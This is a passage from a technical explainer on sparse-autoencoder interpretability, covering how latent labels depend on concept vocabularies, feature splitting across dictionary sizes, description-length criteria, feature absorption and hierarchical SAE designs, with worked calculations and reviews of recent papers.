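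SAGE improved more on the first measure partly because that measure, which generates inputs from a description, penalises labels that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. For example, if we describe a dog unit as "husky", every picture generated from that description will activate the unit, even though the label omits most breeds. Held-out examples can reveal that a label is too narrow, because some of them will activate the unit without matching the label. SAGE's advantage was smaller on held-out examples.

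In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a describer to prefer descriptions that lead to texts that activate the latent more. The describer writes several candidate descriptions of each latent, and another model writes texts from each one to test them. Neuronpedia had described one latent as responding to coding syntax and web development. The trained describer instead named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries. A text written from the new description strongly activated the latent, while one written from Neuronpedia's didn't activate it at all.

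He and colleagues score each candidate description by the single text that activates the latent most. A description that names one strong trigger can therefore score as well as one that covers everything the latent responds to. This works well for removing vague descriptions, but a separate check is needed to catch ones that are too narrow.

### When a broad description is right

A unit that fires on every animal should be labeled "animal", even if that seems vague to a describer who was told to be specific. On the same collection of images, "dog" would match only a third of the images that activate the unit and have a balanced accuracy of 67 percent, while "animal" would score 100 percent.

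Testing a description against near negatives penalises it for being broader than the unit, but not simply for being broad. If a unit responds to animals in general, cats and horses activate it, so they can't be in its contrast set. Its near negatives would be things like plants, statues and stuffed toys, which the label "animal" correctly excludes. For a unit that responds only to dogs, cats and horses would be in the contrast set, and the label "animal" would score lower because it wrongly includes them.

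Interpreters still have to decide how similar the negative examples should be to the inputs that activate the unit. Testing a dog unit on cats can show that "animal" is too broad, but we need wolves to rule out "canine". If the unit fires only on photographs of dogs, we need cartoon dogs to show that "dog" is also too broad. An interpreter could report a description's score against several contrast sets, such as random images, other animals and other canines. Readers could then see which distinctions the description gets right and whether those are the ones they need.

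A perfect score against all of these sets wouldn't show that the unit has one meaning, and neither would a perfect IoU, because the description could be "huskies and taxis". Puri and colleagues accept such a description as long as it covers everything the unit responds to.

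## Why do larger sparse autoencoders give narrower units?

So far, the concept vocabulary has changed while the unit stayed the same. With an SAE, researchers also influence how broad the units are, because they choose the number of latents before training. SAEs with more latents usually have narrower ones, so two researchers who study the same model with SAEs of different sizes can have different units before either writes a label.

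### From one latent to several

Base64 is a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small SAE. A larger SAE had three in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). This replacement of one latent with several narrower ones is called feature splitting.

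Latents also split in much larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one San Francisco latent, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents, but the nearest latents in the smallest SAE were unrelated to earthquakes.

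Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how often it occurs in the text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE with $n$ latents that ever fire had about an even chance of including a concept that made up one token in $n$. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion such latents for an even chance of inclusion. The largest SAE had about 12 million, and the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

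We should therefore expect a dictionary to reach different depths in different branches of a taxonomy. If people write about huskies much more often than otterhounds, then at some dictionary size huskies will have their own latent while otterhounds are still covered only by the "dog" latent.

### Why training favours narrow latents

The loss used to train an SAE doesn't penalise the total number of latents. If one latent covers both beagles and huskies, it can only reconstruct something between the two, which leaves an error on every photograph. With a latent for each breed, the SAE can reconstruct both exactly, with only one latent active at a time. The second latent takes up a place in the dictionary but adds nothing to the loss on photographs where it is inactive.

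The sparsity penalty also favours latents that combine properties. Leask and colleagues give the example of objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. If an SAE has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, a blue square activates two of them. If it has nine, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one.

We can calculate the reduction in the penalty described earlier, which multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its direction. Suppose the model represents a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "blue" and one for "square". Their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, by Pythagoras.

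| Dictionary | Latents needed | Active per object | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| Colour-shape combinations | 9 | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, but the combined latents have the lower loss because fewer of them are active for each object. However, they require a larger dictionary. If the objects also come in three sizes, the dictionary needs nine latents to represent the attributes separately and 27 to represent every combination. Only a large SAE has room for many combinations.

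### Stitching dictionaries together

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's "true features". Leask and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents.

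Their first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE was missing, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. They call these reconstruction latents, and many are finer versions of latents in the smaller SAE.

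Testing every combination would take too long, so the experiment used decoder directions as a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it.

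Leask and colleagues also replaced older latents with the reconstruction latents that resembled them, which almost always reduced the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and then making these replacements, they could move gradually from one dictionary to the next. They repeated this with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94 percent of latents had a close match, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain the differences between sizes.

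The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but where to draw the line between novel and reconstruction latents is less certain. In an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe their cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. The threshold also classifies combinations inconsistently. The "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. A "large blue square" made from three equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each part, so it would count as novel, even though it adds nothing that the three latents don't already represent. Most latents below the threshold did reduce the error, so this problem probably affects only a minority of them.

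### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would. To find out what such latents are made of, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE only 2,304 latents, so it had to build the directions from parts that many of them share.

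The meta-SAE used about four entries per latent and accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The entries for the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, German, and space and astronomy. Those for the rugby latent included sports activities, sports leagues and references to Ireland. Some entries were less relevant to the latent's meaning, such as words starting with a capital E for Einstein and Californian cities for the Android operating system.

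To test these results, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the entries for one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly in 73 percent of 1,000 cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the entries are related to the latent, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. For example, "scientist" and "German" are enough to distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for rugby, but not from one for Max Planck.

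The entries also leave 45 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may be specific to each latent, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If so, each latent is partly a combination and partly something new.

The meta-SAE's entries closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each entry's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents in smaller ones.

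Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete and atomic set of units. Smaller dictionaries miss information, and larger ones contain latents that can be divided into parts. Leask and colleagues studied only two small language models, with dictionaries smaller than those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE analyses decoder weights without testing activations or interventions, so the results don't show which units the model uses.

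In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tries to make latents more atomic by training the main SAE and the meta-SAE together. The main SAE's loss increases when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild its directions. On GPT-2 Large, the average co-occurrence of two latents, adjusted for chance, fell by 7.5 percent. Interpretability improved only slightly, with the average score of the latents' descriptions rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 51.6 percent of matched latents scored higher than before. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent.

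The jointly trained SAE's latents weren't necessarily broader than the ordinary SAE's. It had separate latents for the two meanings of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", while the ordinary SAE used one latent for both. Levinson also concedes that the Einstein latent may belong in the dictionary, even if it divides into parts.

### Subdividing a kind or combining properties

"Beagle" is a narrower concept than "dog", and "blue square" is narrower than "blue" or "square", but only "beagle" is one step down a taxonomy. Beagles, huskies and other breeds are alternative kinds of dog. "Blue square" combines two independent properties, since some blue things aren't square and some squares aren't blue, so we could reach it by narrowing either "blue" or "square".

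The days of the week are a clear case of subdivision. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE, latents that each covered several days in SAEs of intermediate size, and latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the directions for single days.

A broad latent's closeness to the average of narrower ones doesn't prove that it has been subdivided. The average of "blue square", "red square" and "green square" is also close to "square", because the colours largely blend into a common part. Checking whether the narrow latent also resembles a second broad one is more informative. "Blue square" should resemble "blue" as well as "square", and "blue" should be close to the average of the blue shapes. "Monday" shouldn't resemble a second broad latent unless the model also groups it with something else,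 such as deadlines.

A commenter on the stitching post suggests also checking whether the narrow latents fire together. If they rarely do, they are probably alternatives in a taxonomy. If they often do, they may be more like red, green and blue light, which combine to give a continuous range of colours, and none of them would correspond to a separate kind.

Some narrow latents fit both cases. A latent for Einstein subdivides "physicist", but it also combines "scientist", "German" and "famous person", none of which is a kind of any other. An item can have several parents, as "florist" does in WordNet.

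### What splitting does to a claim of monosemanticity

Suppose a researcher studies a small SAE and reports that one latent is monosemantic and means "dog". A larger SAE then has separate latents for beagles and huskies. The original latent still fires on all dogs and nothing else, so it still has one meaning if "dog" counts as one concept. The split shows that the model's activations on beagles and huskies differ enough for separate latents to reduce the SAE's loss, but not that the original latent mixed unrelated things. However, the researcher can no longer claim that "dog" is the smallest unit that can be found in the activations.

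The larger SAE doesn't establish the right level of granularity either, because its beagle latent might split again in a still larger dictionary, perhaps into beagles indoors and beagles outdoors. The best monosemanticity scores also tend to be higher in wide dictionaries, but this is partly because their latents are narrower.

The choice of vocabulary matters differently for combined latents. Suppose all nine coloured shapes are equally common. The table shows the best IoU for a "square" latent from the small SAE and a "blue square" latent from the large one.

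| Latent | List of shapes | List of colours | List of coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Blue square | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

An interpreter with a list of colours would call the "square" latent polysemantic because it fires on all three colours. The same interpreter would find that the "blue square" latent fires on only one colour and might label it "blue". An interpreter with a list of shapes would label it "square". Both would call the "blue square" latent monosemantic, and both labels would be too broad.

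Even a latent that perfectly fits "blue square" may be a poor tool for changing a single property. If a developer turns it up to make a model write about squares, the model may also write more about blue things. Levinson gives this kind of side effect as a reason to want atomic latents.

### Choosing a size by description length

If the loss always rewards more latents, we need some other reason to stop. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimum description length (MDL). Imagine sending someone a model's activations by listing which latents are active and how strongly. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, MDL selects the one that needs the fewest bits. If $L_0$ latents are active on average, the dictionary has $D$ latents, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the length per token is at most about

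$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Fewer active latents shorten the message, but a larger dictionary lengthens it because each active latent takes more bits to identify. For GPT-2, an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per activation. Sending the model's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, the dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in brackets instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than for the ordinary SAE.

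In a test of this method on handwritten digits, the SAEs compared had the same error but different dictionary sizes. Small dictionaries had latents for tiny fragments of digits, and very large ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the data. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest description, and its latents represented pen strokes that occur in several digits.

MDL also gives a condition for when splitting shortens the description. Suppose properties $A$ and $B$ are each present on 10 percent of inputs. We can use two latents, one for each property, or three, for "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. To compare the description lengths of the two versions, we add up the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to specify whether it is on.

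| Inputs with both properties | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 2.5% | 0.94 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 8% | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

In this example, a combined latent becomes worthwhile when the two properties occur together about two and a half times as often as chance would predict. This matches the common intuition that a combination deserves its own name when its parts go together often, as in "guide dog" but not "dog on a Tuesday".

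But MDL doesn't always prevent latents from combining independent properties. In the same calculation for the coloured shapes, the six separate latents need 5.5 bits and the nine combined ones need 4.5. Adding only a "blue square" latent to "blue" and "square" wouldn't shorten the description, but replacing all six separate latents with the nine combined ones does, because every object has exactly one colour and one shape.

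MDL can also favour keeping a broad concept. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that using an "animal" latent and a "bird" latent that can fire only when "animal" does always takes fewer bits. The sparsity penalty works against this design because a bird activates two latents instead of one.

Like category utility, description length can favour a middle level and depends on how often things occur in the collection, so a different set of texts could change the result. It also depends on the reconstruction error the researcher accepts, and comparing SAEs of different sizes requires training many of them.

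Researchers can even use MDL to question whether a single latent should be the unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are small blocks of directions. The largest part of the description identified which entries were active, and this part grew with dictionary size. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Such a block might represent a concept like colour better than a list of separate latents would.

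### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using the one that works best for the task. They used single latents from their GPT-2 dictionaries to predict properties such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. The best size varied across eight data sets. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, but not at every step up in size.

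*Med-SegLens* (2026) also found that a middle size worked best when applying SAEs to models that outline structures in medical images. The researchers compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the model had activations, and chose 16 based on reconstruction, the share of working latents and interpretability. The smallest dictionary had broader latents that were harder to interpret, and the largest had more splitting and many latents that never fired. A doctor who needed to tell two similar tumours apart might still need the largest dictionary.

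No single size is likely to suit every concept. According to another comment on the stitching post, any dictionary will split some concepts too finely and miss others that are too rare. One response is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests dictionaries of several sizes in one SAE. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared Matryoshka SAEs with pruned ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. To prune an SAE, they ranked its latents by average squared activation and kept only as many of the highest-ranked as they needed.

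The nested dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations better, but the pruned ones were more interpretable. Peter and Søgaard use "granularity" to mean the number of latents kept, which isn't quite the same as the granularity of concepts. Pruning removes weak and rare latents but doesn't make the remaining ones broader, so if the full dictionary has latents only for individual dog breeds, no pruned version will have one for dogs in general.

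### Splits that an optimal dictionary has to make

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a mathematical reason not to treat a series of splits as a map of the model's own taxonomy. One result is that a dictionary that minimises the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty can't contain a latent that fires only when another latent is already active.

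Suppose a model represents a labrador by adding a labrador direction $l$ to a general dog direction $d$. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent, a labrador activates both, and the penalty is proportional to $\lVert d \rVert + \lVert l \rVert$. If the labrador latent's direction is instead $d + l$, and the dog latent stays inactive on labradors, the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is proportional to $\lVert d + l \rVert$. This is smaller unless $d$ and $l$ point the same way.

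The optimal dictionary therefore replaces nested concepts with ones that don't overlap. It may have a latent for each breed, or it may keep a "dog" latent that fires only on breeds without their own latents. Either way, it doesn't have a latent for all dogs alongside one for labradors, even though we assumed that the model represents both. So the absence of a general dog latent from a large SAE is not evidence that the model lacks a general concept of dogs.

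We also can't infer that a model has finer concepts because its dictionary has narrower latents. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data that formed two round clusters with no smaller groups inside them. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents still had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of penalty weights. In GPT-2 Small, their SAEs spread a single binary property over at least ten latents, which fired on small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

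Splitting can also continue for a long time. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has unlimited space, giving any input that activates two latents a single latent of its own leads to a lower loss. Inputs can share a latent only if their activations lie in the same direction from a central point and differ only in strength. New latents stop helping once the error on every input is below a limit set by the weight of the sparsity penalty.

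*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes an experiment that fits this account. Researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a task with a limited number of known features, then trained SAEs on them with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a very weak penalty it kept growing at every size they tried. Levelling off is a useful sign that an SAE has stopped splitting features, though where it happens depends partly on the chosen penalty.

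Dorrell also tested the theory on a real SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. None of 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent rarely fired on English text and seemed to respond to French loan words. On French Wikipedia it fired widely, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. Two latents that look like separate concepts in one collection of text can therefore look like a broad concept and a special case of it in another.

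The theory describes ideal dictionaries, but the encoders in real SAEs may not reach the optimum. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked them only for pairs and samples of latents.

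## Why do broad units miss some of their own instances?

If an SAE has a latent for huskies, its "dog" latent may stop firing on huskies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, because the narrow latent takes over the broad latent's share of the reconstruction.

### A dog latent that is silent on huskies

Suppose a model represents every dog with a direction $d$ and adds a direction $h$ if the dog is a husky. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The model's activations are then $x = d$ for a beagle and $x = d + h$ for a husky. An SAE has one latent for dogs and one for huskies, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

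$$f_{\text{dog}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((d - \delta h)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_{\text{husky}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot x)$$

$$\hat{x} = f_{\text{dog}}\, d + f_{\text{husky}}\,(h + \delta d)$$

On a beagle, the dog latent fires at 1, the husky latent is silent, and the reconstruction is $d$. On a husky, the dog latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the husky latent at 1, so

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,d + (h + \delta d) = d + h$$

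The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the sparsity penalty on huskies is not the same.

| Absorption | Dog latent on a husky | Husky latent's direction | Penalty on a husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\delta = 0$) | 1 | $h$ | $2\lambda$ |
| Half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 0.5 | $h + 0.5d$ | $1.62\lambda$ |
| Full ($\delta = 1$) | 0 | $h + d$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Chanin and colleagues use a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions, so their penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Full absorption gives the lowest value of either penalty.

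Shi and colleagues point out that this calculation covers only one family of SAEs, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. Dorrell's result on nested latents is more general. Under that result, absorption is a form of feature splitting in which the dog latent responds only to the remaining breeds.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but absorbed the broad feature when a narrow one occurred only alongside it. When the broad feature also varied in strength, its latent fired weakly on inputs with both features (0.22 instead of 1.00) and did not fire if the broad feature was a little weaker than usual.

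### Words that start with S

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, a task where the right answer is always known. They trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations, then searched for the SAE latent that best matched each probe.

One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the S latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent usually does.

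The model also relied on that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the average for the other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" latent's direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues then measured how often absorption happens. They counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, every latent for the letter was inactive, and one other latent clearly carried the letter information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The average rate reached about 35 percent in some SAEs and rose with SAE size and sparsity. These figures are probably too low because they leave out partial absorption and cases where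 several latents together carry the letter information. But Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and gave no estimate of false positives.

Some ways of dividing a concept are harmless. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lowercase L, and anyone who wants to detect the letter can use both. Absorption is harder to correct because the instances the broad latent misses are spread over many other latents.

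### What later tests found

Zhang and colleagues studied 7,067 absorbing latents from 31 SAEs and found that almost none was nested with the letter latent it replaced. This is partly automatic, since an absorbing latent fires on tokens where the letter latent doesn't fire. The more informative finding is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, the S latent missed 682 tokens that start with S, and one latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responded to "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController".

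"St anywhere" overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a kind of it, so the example of dogs and huskies doesn't quite fit these cases. Where the two concepts overlapped, the SAE used the more specific latent. Absorption was also spread across many latents, with an average of about 79 absorbing latents per letter in one large SAE.

A latent can fail to fire on a token for reasons other than absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that only 19 percent of the tokens a letter's latent missed were absorbed. Many of the missed tokens were Indonesian verbs whose first letter the model represents only weakly.

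Most of this evidence comes from spelling, and we don't know how well the rates carry over to concepts like dogs or deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

The word "absorption" has another meaning in Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, where a parent concept and its children collapse into one shared direction. Suppose an input contains $k$ kinds of fruit. Separate latents cost $\lambda$ each, while a single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ in total but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each kind. The shared latent is cheaper when

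$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This favours a broad latent only if several kinds occur together. If each input contains just one kind, the broad latent saves nothing.

### What should we call the leftover latent?

The earlier collection of 800 photographs illustrates the problem for labels. Suppose a latent would fire on all 400 animals, but a husky latent has absorbed the huskies. The first latent now fires on the beagles, tabbies and Siamese cats, but not on the huskies.

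| Concept list | Best label | IoU | Concepts with active photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight leaf kinds | Beagle, tabby or siamese | 0.33 | 3 |
| Dog, cat, car, boat | Cat | 0.67 | 2 |
| Animal, vehicle | Animal | 0.75 | 1 |

With the broadest concept list, a latent that fires on every animal except huskies looks like an animal detector that misses a quarter of animals. With the narrowest list, it looks like a polysemantic latent with three meanings. The middle list gives it the label "cat", which is wrong for every beagle. No level of the taxonomy fits the latent, because the taxonomy has no node for "animal except husky".

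Formulas like those of Mu and Andreas can express "animal AND NOT husky", which fits perfectly. But a formula with 79 exceptions would be little better than a list of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found indirect evidence that such leftovers are hard to describe. They took 120 pairs of latents that often fire together and had a language model write rules for different sets of tokens. The rules for tokens that activated both latents worked well in 31 percent of pairs, while the rules for tokens that activated only one worked well in just 1 to 4 percent.

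Interpreters can easily overlook absorption because the missing inputs never appear among a latent's top examples. Those examples all fit the label "animal", so precision on them is perfect, and only a test of recall would reveal the gap. Common breeds are the most likely to have their own latents, so a "dog" latent may well miss those breeds before rarer ones.

An alarm on a "deception" latent would likewise miss any kind of lie that a narrower latent had absorbed. The developer could add the narrower latent to the alarm, but would first have to find it. If labelled examples are available, a probe trained on them may be a better choice. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE's letter latents matched the probes' average F1 score.

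### Keeping several levels in one dictionary

The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE discourage absorption. Suppose the first group of latents includes "dog" and the second adds "husky". If the dog latent doesn't fire on huskies, the first group alone reconstructs those inputs poorly.

In our two-latent example, the first group's squared error on a husky is $1 + \delta^2$. The 1 comes from the missing husky direction, and $\delta^2$ from the part of the dog direction that the dog latent leaves out. Full absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss and saves only $0.59\lambda$. A little absorption still lowers the loss, because $\delta^2$ is tiny when $\delta$ is small. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when $\delta$ is about 0.09, so with nesting the dog latent fires at 0.91 on huskies, rather than not at all, and at 1 on other dogs.

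There are two ways to nest:

- **Nested dictionaries:** the SAE reconstructs the input from its first 96 latents, for example, then its first 288, and so on up to the full dictionary.
- **Nested sparsity:** the SAE reconstructs the input from its 64 most active latents, then its 128 most active, and so on. Any latent can be among the first 64 on a given input.

Shi and colleagues report that, in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, for every type except Matryoshka SAEs. They also caution that the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs supplies a hierarchy in advance, so finding a hierarchy in the SAE isn't evidence that the model uses one.

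Other designs specify which latents belong together. H-SAE gives each broad latent its own small set of narrower ones, which can fire only when the broad latent does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule but lets training move inactive narrow latents from one broad latent to another. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption scores, both better than those of ordinary SAEs.

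One latent can be active whenever another is without representing a broader version of the same concept. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The time latent fired only weakly on those words, and the two concepts have no obvious connection. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the direction of the child concept, which excludes this pair.

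### Testing the hierarchies

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for a good hierarchy. The table applies them to a parent latent for "tennis" and a child latent for "tennis racket".

| Requirement | What it means here |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand what each latent responds to |
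| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" resemble one another |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, "tennis" usually fires at least as strongly |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, at least one of its children often does too |
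| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its most active child does |

These hierarchies are looser than a taxonomy because a child can be a part or aspect of its parent rather than a kind of it. For example, "tennis racket" can be a child of "tennis".

Grandien and colleagues tested six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a recent open model that handles text and images. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy. For the other types, they made one latent the parent of another if it was active on at least 90 percent of the other's activations, weighted by strength. They then removed noisy latents and redundant links. The table shows the number of levels in the deepest branch, averaged over three training runs.

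| SAE type | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Separate groups with different sparsity penalties | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 5.7 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| H-SAE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Matching pursuit | None | None | 1.3 |

Most of these hierarchies are shallower than their deepest branch suggests. On CLIP, only 80 of the 2,120 latents in the ordinary SAE's hierarchy were below the second level, compared with 1,147 of 3,341 for the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, so similar latents rarely fire together and there is almost no hierarchy.

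In the deepest hierarchy, latents on the second level were clearly more specific than those on the first, but there was little further change below that. About 1,700 of its latents on CLIP also had an IoU above 0.5 with their closest sibling, so many may be near-duplicates. In H-SAE, children fired consistently with their parents, as the design requires, but many had no recognisable meaning. For example, the children of a parent for kitchens and living rooms had no clear connection to either.

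### Specificity and soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues treat whichever of two latents has the higher MonoSemanticity score as the more specific one. The score, introduced by Pach and colleagues, measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. A parent should score lower than its child because it is broader, so a low score in this comparison is desirable for a broad latent.

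They also tested this use of the score on the ImageNet hierarchy, treating each category as a unit that fires on all its members and nothing else. The narrower category scored higher in 94 percent of parent-child pairs. These imaginary units all match their categories perfectly, so impurity can't explain the differences in score. This is strong evidence that we shouldn't rank latents of different breadth by their MonoSemanticity scores.

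However, Grandien and colleagues also use the score as a baseline for coherence. They had to look at the images to establish that H-SAE's low-scoring children were incoherent and not just broad.

Grandien and colleagues' main negative result is that many parents fired less strongly as their children fired more strongly, in every type of SAE with enough parents and children to test. They call this soft absorption. It resembles the partial absorption in the artificial data, and our calculation suggests why nesting might not remove it. Soft absorption can make an interpreter who counts a latent as active only above some threshold miss instances on which the latent does fire. If a strong "husky" activation reduces "dog" from 1 to 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 will exclude the husky.

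A weaker parent isn't always a mistake. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a picture of an egg, where the model may assign more confidence to the picture showing an egg than to it relating to chickens. This is why they average over many images.

Their method can't measure how common complete absorption is. If a dog latent doesn't activate on huskies, it fails the 90 percent rule and doesn't become the parent of the husky latent. Absorption may therefore be one reason most of the hierarchies are shallow.

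### One latent for swimming pools and billiards

One latent in the deepest CLIP hierarchy has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues label it "pool" and attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captioned pictures, which brings together things that share a word.

The number of meanings an interpreter counts for a latent that responds to swimming pools, ponds and billiard tables depends on the interpreter's vocabulary. If the vocabulary is a list of English words, the interpreter will probably count one meaning, "pool". A list of kinds of object gives two, because swimming pools and ponds are both bodies of water but billiard tables are not. A finer list separates swimming pools from ponds and gives three. In a taxonomy of objects, the lowest common ancestor of a pond and a billiard table would be close to the root, so the latent would look about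 as mixed as the unit for huskies and taxis.

Under a vocabulary based on CLIP's own similarities, these pictures would form one group, because CLIP represents them as related. The latent could therefore score as quite coherent when CLIP is the encoder used to measure similarity. It would probably score lower with DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. Both scores would be valid measures of different kinds of similarity.

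The shared-word explanation is plausible, and we could test it by training CLIP on French captions. French uses "piscine" for a swimming pool and "billard" for billiards, so the grouping should disappear if it depends on the English word "pool". If the grouping remains, the pictures may have something else in common, such as a flat, brightly coloured surface with a raised edge.

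## Can the model's own computation settle the right level?

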